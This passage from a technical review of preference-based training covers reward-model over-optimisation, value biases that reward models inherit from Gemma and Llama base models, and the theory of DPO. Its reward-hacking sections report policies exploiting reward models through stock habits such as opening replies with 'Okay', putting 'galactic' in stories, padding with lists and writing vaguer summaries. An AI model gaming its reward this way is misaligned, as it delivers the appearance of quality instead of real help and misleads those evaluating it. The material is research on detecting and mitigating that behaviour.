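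Helpfulness gave a different result. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. After reinforcement learning, they made up roughly half of replies when the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its five members. The raters showed no overall preference for lists, so something else must have contributed. Raters may have liked lists for some prompts and disliked them for others, and the reward models may have generalised only the first pattern. Alternatively, the shared corpus or architecture may have favoured lists. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it varied neither the raters nor the corpus.

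The other two changes were on XSum/NLI, where summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A vague summary contains less that could be false. Ensembles helped little on this task, and ensembles across pretraining runs were hardly better than ensembles across fine-tuning seeds. These reward models shared an error even though they were trained on labels for individual examples, so such errors are not limited to comparison data.

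*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if each member's errors average out to zero, the loss from using an ensemble in place of the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of reward models in the ensemble. The guarantee does not cover errors that all members share, because these do not average out. Members can also agree on a wrong score, which limits the use of ensembles to measure uncertainty.

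### Retraining on new comparisons and discovered exploits

If reward hacking comes from gaps in the preference data, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the answers the policy now gives. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, then trained a new reward model and a new policy.

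The remedy partly worked. In the first round, answers became worse than the starting policy's once the divergence passed about 200, but this did not happen in later rounds. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones, and restarting each policy from the original one was safer than continuing from a policy that had already deteriorated. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The simulated rater always judged the same comparison the same way, which makes this test easier than one with people.

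Many developers now avoid the problem in mathematics and programming by checking answers automatically, but open-ended tasks still need reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward hacking persists on these tasks with current models. They trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 as a counsellor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the counsellor model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

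Baldo and colleagues' own method uses a second language model to look for such habits during training and write penalties for them. With these penalties, the counselling policy ended at 3.80 on MindEval. The search also produced a list of the habits, which they used to test whether retraining could fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply showed none of the listed habits and the rejected reply showed at least one.

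Retraining did not prevent further hacking. The MindEval score of a policy trained on the new reward model again rose and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept climbing. Most of the policy's new habits differed from the first set. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%, so the standard test would not have revealed their different weaknesses.

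Such pairs constrain the scores of known exploits, but the policy can still find answers that neither set of comparisons covers. The experiment is a hard test of retraining in some ways and a weak one in others. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once and on one task, and a language model, not the psychologists, decided which replies showed a bad habit. They also chose the preferred replies partly for their high scores under the old reward model, which could have carried some of its errors into the new one. Another approach is to search for adversarial inputs before training a policy, so that raters can label comparisons that the reward model is likely to get wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) do this in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*

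## Gemma and Llama reward models: the influence of the base model on values

The base models in the T5 experiments all learned from the same corpus, so the experiments could not show whether a reward model inherits a bias towards some kinds of content from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, two families of openly available language models that developers often turn into reward models.

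### Scoring every one-word answer

The method, called exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In it, reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This is feasible because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. Unlike sampling from a policy, the search cannot miss a high-scoring one-token answer. But many tokens are fragments of words or code, and the search leaves out any word that takes more than one token to write.

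The researchers compare ranks rather than raw scores because reward models score on very different scales. The average token score ranged from about −30 to 17 across the ten models they tested.

Two of the ten reward models had the same developer and the same preference data but different base models. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest score to "LOVE", with "felicity", "sonder" and "wonder" close behind. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code.

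The 2025 paper gave only weak statistical evidence that the base model was responsible. On its own, the base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly two models ranked tokens. When Christian and colleagues added each model's position on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, that position explained far more than the base model did.

### Agency and communion in ten public models

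For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, with a list of words that psychologists had already classified. Agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "friends" and "family", concern relationships. The researchers wrote 54 prompts by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time", and three ways of requesting a single word. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

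When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is important because a reward model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would rank them high for both kinds of prompt.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists usually call medium. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The two families overlap a good deal, since if the ranks were normally distributed, a random value from the higher family would exceed one from the lower family about 61% of the time.

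The difference is clearer among the top-scoring tokens, which matter most to a policy optimized for high scores. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama models. Llama models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma models, since their top tens still contain more communion words than agency words.

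A second word list, based on five "moral foundations", gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how each family scores those words in general rather than a difference in values.

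The survey alone cannot establish that the base model causes the difference. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion. The developers also used different training methods and data. The 54 prompts are all rewordings of two questions, so they show that the result holds across different phrasings but provide little evidence about other questions of value.

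### The same difference in the base models' probabilities

If the lean comes from the base model, it should be present before any reward training. To test this, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer to the same prompts. For the best thing, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and for the worst thing the pattern reversed. The same held for both the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and the pretrained versions, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source.

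The researchers also looked for the largest differences between the two families across all shared tokens, without choosing a word list in advance. Suppose Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q. The obvious measure is log q − log p, but it is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log difference of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 50% has a difference of only 1.6. They therefore multiplied by the average probability:

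score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first token now scores about 0.000000003 and the second 0.48. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. The measure ranked those ten words highest.

The table compares Llama 3.2 3B with three sizes of Gemma. A positive score means that Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark.

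| Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 |

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with size. Each row of the table uses the same Llama model, so growth along a row means that larger Gemma models make "Freedom" less probable and "Love" more probable. Larger models may simply concentrate their probability on one answer, so the growth is not good evidence that reward models built on them would differ more.

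How the lean reaches a reward model is less clear, because the scoring layer, which usually starts with random weights, replaces the layer that produces these probabilities. The lean must therefore persist in the features that the scoring layer takes as input. It may reach the scores as it would in the linear model, where the comparisons determine which features count as good and the base model determines which answers have them. If so, reversing every choice in the training data would probably reverse the lean. Christian and colleagues say that finding the mechanism will require studying the networks' internal workings.

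### Two bases trained on the same comparisons

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same settings for both, with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and two passes over the data. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

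The researchers saved a checkpoint of each Skywork model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on every checkpoint. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the first checkpoint. Training on the same comparisons narrowed it until about step 4,000 of 9,578, and the remaining gap then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama model moved the other way, ranking "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

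With Unified Feedback, the final gap was smaller when the models had more data, and at around 100,000 comparisons it largely disappeared. The switch between datasets made little difference. Every model made two passes over its data, so the model with 106,000 comparisons also had about eight times as many training steps as the one with 13,000. The smaller gap could come from the new information in the extra comparisons or from longer training, which gives the network more time to move away from its starting point. Repeating the smaller datasets to match the number of training steps would help separate these explanations.

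The result also does not extend to a third base model. In an exploratory test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and these leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma models did. The gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened, and it remained after 106,000 Unified Feedback comparisons. If the comparisons had determined how these words should rank, training on enough of them should have brought all three models together. A hundred thousand comparisons was therefore roughly enough for one pair of base models on one pair of word categories, but it is not a general threshold.

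Recent reward models use far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes models trained on 26 million selected comparisons, about 245 times as many as the largest of these experiments used. Differences between base models might be negligible at that scale, but the Qwen result is a reason not to assume they are.

These experiments have two further weaknesses. The training curves follow a single prompt, and the researchers fixed the random seeds, so they did not measure how much the gap varies between runs. The T5 experiments showed that seeds alone can make reward models disagree. However, seeds are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the public models, the new models and the base models' probabilities all lean the same way.

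### Who the Skywork raters were

Most of the raters in the Skywork experiment were not people. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe assembling the dataset from existing sources. The table covers the first version of the dataset, which had about 82,000 comparisons.

| Source of the labels | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 | 59,539 | 73% |
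| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Liu and colleagues later removed about 5,000 comparisons, mostly from the ArmoRM group, because the prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Christian and colleagues used this second version. Nearly half of the human-labelled comparisons come from a safety dataset in which people marked each prompt as harmful or harmless and each answer as a refusal or not. Under a fixed rule, refusals then counted as the better answers to harmful prompts, and helpful answers as the better ones to harmless prompts.

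Training a Gemma model on Skywork partly trains it to imitate ArmoRM, a Llama reward model, on answers mostly written by Llama models. ArmoRM is also one of the ten public models in the survey. If it shares its family's lean towards agency, the labels could reflect that lean, and some of the Gemma model's movement towards agency could come from Llama's influence instead of any human preference. The experiment is still a fair test of the base model's effect, since both new models learned from the same labels, but it doesn't reliably measure how far either model is from human raters.

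### The gap after 630,000 comparisons

Christian and colleagues also report a large gap between Gemma and Llama reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method was designed to preserve features of the base model, so the gap may not show that the base model's influence would persist through this much data under other methods.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, describe the method. Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token alongside the new scoring layer, and both layers read the same internal features. Training minimises

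L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_text measures how well the network still generates text, and α sets the balance. In the simplest version, L_text rewards the network for making the preferred answers probable. A change to the features that improves the scores but damages text generation now has a cost, so training retains more of what the base model learned.

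The large gap could therefore mean that 630,000 comparisons are too few to remove the base model's influence, or that L_text preserved it. An experiment that varied α while holding the base model and data fixed could distinguish these explanations. Christian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for more targeted experiments. The same problem affects the contrast between "love" and "freedom" above, because both of those models were also trained with this method, as was one other model in the survey. The later experiments are more informative because they use ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

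### Testing the strong claim

The strong claim is that off-support scores express the base model's values and not the raters'. These results can test that claim only if the one-word answers are off-support, and Christian and colleagues do not measure how often such answers appear in either dataset. They are probably rare, since Liu and colleagues report that answers in the first version of Skywork averaged 527 tokens and that about half of the ArmoRM-labelled comparisons concerned mathematics. But an average does not rule out some very short answers. Counting the one-word answers in both datasets would show how rare they are, and searching for comparisons between agency and communion words would be more useful still.

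In the controlled experiment, changing the base model while holding the preference comparisons fixed moved the scores in the direction that the base model's probabilities predicted. If the scored answers lie outside the support of the preference data, this result meets the first requirement of the strong claim.

The second requirement is that the scores hardly change when the raters change. The similar results from Skywork and Unified Feedback fit this, but they are weak evidence because those datasets were not chosen to differ over agency and communion. A stronger test would use two groups of raters with opposite views on, say, whether an answer should encourage independence or closeness to family, and check whether one-word scores followed the raters or the base model. The gap did narrow, so the comparisons evidently moved the scores, which already counts against the strongest form of the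 claim.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide evidence that scores for new responses can also reflect patterns in the raters' choices. For each of two human preference datasets, they trained 25 reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, each on a random subset of the data. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five, so they could measure how training on a comparison changed the prediction for it.

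On unseen comparisons, the reward models relied too heavily on simple features that often go with human preference, such as length and compliance with the request. In one dataset, where the answers came from 21 language models, the reward models also learned to favour the style of the language models that people usually preferred. The reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons in which a person had chosen an answer from one of the less popular language models. Verhoeven and colleagues used one model family throughout, so they could not measure how much the base model contributed. Their held-out comparisons also came from the same datasets as the training data and were not strictly off-support. Still, the reward models' fault was that they exaggerated a real human preference, which is different from replacing it with the base model's.

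The closest thing to a replication of the 2026 experiment studied policies instead of reward models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods. They then gave the policies short scenarios about politeness. In one, a person has baked a cake, and someone who privately rates it from one to five stars must choose how to describe it. The researchers used the policies' choices to estimate how much weight each policy put on being informative and on being kind.

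The Qwen policies put more weight on being informative than the Llama policies did, with both datasets and both methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and most of the differences between bases remained afterwards. The dataset also had an effect. Training on UltraFeedback, which rates instruction-following and truthfulness, raised the weight on being informative, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, gave more weight to kindness. Murthy and colleagues describe the feedback as shifting a course that the base model had set. This supports the view that both the base model and the raters affect the result, and that the base model's influence can persist through a normal amount of preference training.

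### Whether inherited values are human values

Even if a reward model inherits its ranking of "love" and "freedom" from its base model, one could argue that the ranking may still reflect broader human opinion, if not the raters' own. Pretraining text is overwhelmingly human writing, and much of it is about what people value. The raters were a small group, and their comparisons mostly concerned other matters. On a question they never considered, a summary of what millions of people have written might even be a better guide.

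Some evidence supports this reply. Yang and colleagues tested their method, which preserves the base model's ability to generate text, on preference datasets unlike the training data. With 400,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma base, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 71.2% to 73.4% on human judgements of chatbot answers. Keeping more of the base model thus improved agreement with the reference judgements. However, freezing the base model's features completely did worse than ordinary training, so adapting those features to the comparisons also helped. These tests measure the quality of ordinary answers, and a reward model that agrees with the reference judgements on those may still disagree about values.

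One difficulty is that people write about many things they do not endorse. A blog post from the Cosmos Institute quotes the view that models "inherit all of us" and not only the best of us. The reward models' scores may show an example of this. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues report that more common English words received higher scores from all ten reward models when the question was about the best thing, and from seven of the ten when it was about the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the first result. After allowing for this, the effect appeared in two models for the best thing and eight for the worst. How often people use a word is not a judgement of how good or bad the thing is.

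Another difficulty is that Llama and Gemma both learned largely from human text but still lean in different directions. "Human values" in general therefore cannot explain why one reward model puts "freedom" first and another puts "love" first. The difference must come from the selection of text or something else about how each company trained its models.

Disagreement of this kind proves that at least one reward model departs from the raters' values, provided that the raters as a group have a single true probability of choosing one word over the other. In the 2025 paper's example, the Llama model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28, which under the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose "freedom" 75% of the time. The Gemma model scored "love" at 4.34. "Freedom" was not among its highest-scoring tokens, so it scored at most 3.86, and the model predicts that raters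 would choose "love" at least 62% of the time.

The proviso matters because raters may have no settled view about which of two abstract nouns is the greatest thing ever. Their choice could depend on the wording, their mood or the other options, in which case there is no true probability for either model to get wrong. The argument also leaves open which model is wrong, and whether both are.

Agreement between two reward models proves less than disagreement, because both models can share an error. Training on 100,000 comparisons nearly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but the models may have converged on the raters' values or on some other ranking that the training data and both base models favoured. In the politeness experiment, one training method brought all four combinations of base model and dataset to about 0.7, on a scale from 0 (the speaker wants to appear purely kind) to 1 (purely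 informative). Murthy and colleagues cite estimates of 0.36 to 0.49 for people. The comparison is rough, because the people were instructed to be informative, kind or both and the policies had no such instructions, but it shows how models could agree without matching people.

Checking which reward models are right requires fresh human judgements. Christian and colleagues came closest to this in their 2025 paper, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The researchers used the ten reward models to score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

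The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the website's users, and about 78% in the same order as another reward model. The 65% is well above the 50% expected by chance, which gives some support to the reply about human text. But the reward models also shared rankings that the users did not. The users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the users and about 6,600th among the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the cause, because the names of identity groups often appear in rejected answers. If so, this shared error came from the preference comparisons, not the base model.

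The gap between 65% and 78% may overstate how much the models share an error. Some items had only a few human choices, which makes the human ranking noisy and lowers its agreement with any other ranking. The website's users also saw pictures, answered a vaguer question ("Which do you rank higher?") and were not a representative sample of people. Most importantly, they were not the raters who had supplied the preference data, so the comparison does not test whether the scores match the opinions that the reward models were trained to predict.

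Opinion surveys offer better-documented groups of people for comparison. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with people's answers. On one dataset, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for the worst reward model to 0.93 for the best, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement varied more between reward models than between groups of people. The reward models differed in both their preference data and their base models, so the result does not isolate the base model's effect. The percentages also depend on the scale of the scores, because small differences in score produce nearly even percentages and large ones put almost all the weight on one answer.

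The reward models were more consistent in which groups they matched best. Elle ranked groups by how closely each model matched their answers to a set of US survey questions, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. Southerners and people with less formal education were near the top. The models tracked human opinion to some extent, but comparing them only with one another would not have revealed that they tracked some people's opinions more closely than others'.

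A more direct test would be to ask the people who supplied a preference dataset to compare one-word answers to the same 54 prompts. Researchers could then compare their choices with the scores of reward models built from each base and trained on that dataset. If the raters consistently chose "freedom", the Gemma model's lean toward "love" would misrepresent their preferences, even if many other people would have chosen "love".

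## Direct preference optimisation: what happens to answers no one compared

The reward models discussed so far are separate from the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's probabilities define a score for every possible answer, including answers that no rater saw. Because those probabilities must sum to one, training on two answers can change how often the policy gives a third.

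### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the best policy under the penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

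r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. The remaining term is the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Substituting it into the usual loss gives

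L = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised training on stored pairs, with no sampling from the policy. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a function of the prompt. DPO could therefore return the right policy if the network can represent it, but the theorem does not imply that the comparisons are enough to identify that policy.

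### Two policies that fit the same choices

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and never see C. Both policies in the table fit the raters' choices perfectly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| First policy | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Implicit reward | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 |
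| Second policy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Implicit reward | −1.61 | −3.00 | 1.50 |

Under both policies, A's implicit reward is 1.386 above B's, which gives the correct 80% preference for A. But under the first policy, C's implicit reward is 0.47 below A's, which implies that raters would prefer C to A 38% of the time. Under the second, it is 3.11 above A's, which implies 96%. Any policy that makes A four times as likely as B has the same loss.

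C is in the same position as answer F in the six-answer example. A separate reward model trained on these choices could also score C 3.11 points above A, and the penalised objective would then lead to the second policy. Either policy could be right, depending on what raters would think of C.

### How an unseen answer gains probability

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this on a problem with eight prompts and eight answers. Each prompt had one correct answer, and the comparisons covered only some of the pairs. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an answer that appeared in no comparison from 0.11 to 0.23.

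Xu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model and optimised a policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which PPO applies to answers it samples during training. The test is a small illustration and does not estimate how often this happens in a language model.

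The paper also proves that the policies the two-stage method can produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Its example of a policy outside the subset uses a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and one comparison, in which the first answer wins. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, but the two-stage method cannot produce it because the reference policy gives the third answer zero probability. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, this difference disappears in theory, because for any policy DPO can return, an unrestricted reward model can represent a reward that makes that policy optimal.

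Training can raise the probability of an unseen answer. Suppose the policy has one adjustable raw score for each answer and converts these scores to probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does for tokens. Gradient descent on the A–B comparisons raises A's raw score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. From the reference probabilities above, training ends at (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), so C loses a little. If the reference probabilities were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, training would end at (0.27, 0.47, 0.27). C gains here because B loses more probability than A gains.

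Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a theorem that gradient descent leaves the probability of an answer outside the support unchanged. In the calculation above, this is true of C's raw score but not of its probability. Their broader point still holds, since DPO receives no direct signal to promote a good answer that no comparison includes. They also show that if preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the best policy is proportional to

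π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

For an answer that appears in neither distribution, the ratio is 0/0.

Unanimous choices can push more probability towards unseen answers. When the data contain a single comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with reference probabilities of 0.4 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one. Raising the preferred answer's probability to 1 would add only 0.92 to the log-ratio that DPO training increases, while cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.001 would add 4.6. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, in which case the lost probability must go to answers outside the pair.

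Cho and colleagues' remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities, so driving the current probability to zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. With a single pair, the best policy under the new loss gives the preferred answer a probability of 1. This stops probability from going to unseen answers, but it would also eliminate an unseen answer that raters would have liked more.

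### Song and colleagues' three-answer proposition

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that earlier counterexamples relied on unanimous raters or arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Their proposition assumes that the true scores are bounded and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. There are three possible answers, and the reference policy, which supplies the answers for comparison, never produces the third. The proposition also assumes that the implicit reward, including its constant, matches the true score with a mean squared error of at most ε on the answers the reference policy produces. This last assumption favours DPO, because comparisons alone cannot determine the constant.

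Even so, some policy meets all these conditions and has a penalised objective of minus infinity. One such policy makes the implicit reward of each of the first two answers too low by √ε. If √ε is 0.1 and β is 1, each answer has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability, which leaves 9.5% for the third answer. The gap between the first two implicit rewards is still correct, so no comparison of those answers could reveal the error. The divergence is infinite because the policy sometimes gives the third answer, which the reference policy never gives.

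The divergence is infinite only because the third answer's reference probability is exactly zero. If that probability were one in 10⁴⁰, the answer would add about 8.5 to the divergence, which is still a large penalty. The proposition also shows only that such a policy exists. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that it is unclear whether DPO training could return it.

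Song and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DPO. If no policy can make any answer more than K times as likely as the reference policy does, DPO falls short of the best possible objective by at most a constant times K√ε. For a language model that can produce any string, K could easily exceed 10⁴⁰, which makes the guarantee useless. The two-stage method needs a weaker condition. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, so the bound K needs to hold only for policies within that limit. With R at 5 and β at 0.1, the limit is 100, which still allows very large changes in the probabilities of individual answers.

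Song and colleagues also report a case where DPO extrapolates well. They described 100 answers with 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, none involving the best answer. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, while the preferred answers in the data became less likely on average, so a fall in their probability is not always a fault. In a second experiment, 500 answers shared no features and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

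### Sampling without new judgements

The divergence from the reference policy is an average over the policy's own answers, so estimating it requires sampling from the policy. It doesn't require raters, because software can calculate the probability of any sampled answer under both policies. Song and colleagues use such an estimate in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which trains on stored comparisons with the DPO loss and adds a divergence penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled samples.

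They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia language model and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The three-answer example shows what the extra samples can and cannot do. Many policies make A four times as likely as B, and a very small divergence penalty selects the one closest to the reference policy, which is (0.61, 0.15, 0.23). Its divergence is 0.15, compared with 1.17 for the policy that gives C 90% of the time, so the penalty rules out that extreme policy. The penalty also places C's implicit reward 0.28 below A's, regardless of what raters think of C. Only judgements of C, for example from raters who compare it with A, could show how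 much raters like it.

The same is true of the penalty in reinforcement learning. PPO samples answers that no rater has seen, but the reward model scores them, so they add no human judgements unless someone labels them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still has a lower win rate than PPO and suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalise better.

### An energy-based model with a unique solution

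In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat having several best-fitting policies as a flaw in the preference model. DPO's solution matches that of the penalised objective only if the implicit reward rises one for one with the true reward across all answers. Because Bradley-Terry estimates are not always unique, the DPO loss can have many minimisers, and only one of them meets this condition.

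Hong and colleagues instead propose an energy-based model, which defines probabilities by giving every possible outcome a score. They prove that this model always has a unique maximum-likelihood solution and that the solution has the required relationship to the true reward. The practical version, Energy Preference Alignment, approximates the model's objective and can train on ordinary pairs or larger sets of answers. They report that it consistently outperformed DPO on open benchmarks.

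A unique solution is useful, but it cannot replace missing judgements. If raters have compared only A and B, any single score a method gives C must come from its assumptions or from how it constructs its training examples.

### Full coverage with too small a policy class

The three-answer example assumes that a policy can assign any probabilities to the answers. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can produce only some implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. Pukdee and colleagues found the same kind of projection for reward models, but it arose because raters did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, not because the policy class was limited.

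In their example, answers K, M and N have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, so all three are covered. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for K, e^(−θ) for M and 1 for N. Making K more likely relative to N therefore makes M less likely. The table shows the results with unlimited comparisons and β = 1.

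| Training | K | M | N | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between K and N | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
| Correct reward model, then the penalised objective | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the third row, the other two pairs each make up 5% of the comparisons. Most of the data show that K is better than N, and the policy can fit this preference only by making M, the best answer, less likely. Training therefore makes the policy worse. A separate reward model with three free scores would learn all three gaps from the same data, and optimising the same one-parameter policy against it would raise the average reward.

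This result does not contradict the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove, which assumes that the implicit reward is already accurate on the reference policy's answers. The one-parameter policy cannot satisfy that assumption, so coverage is not enough unless the policy can also express the raters' preferences.

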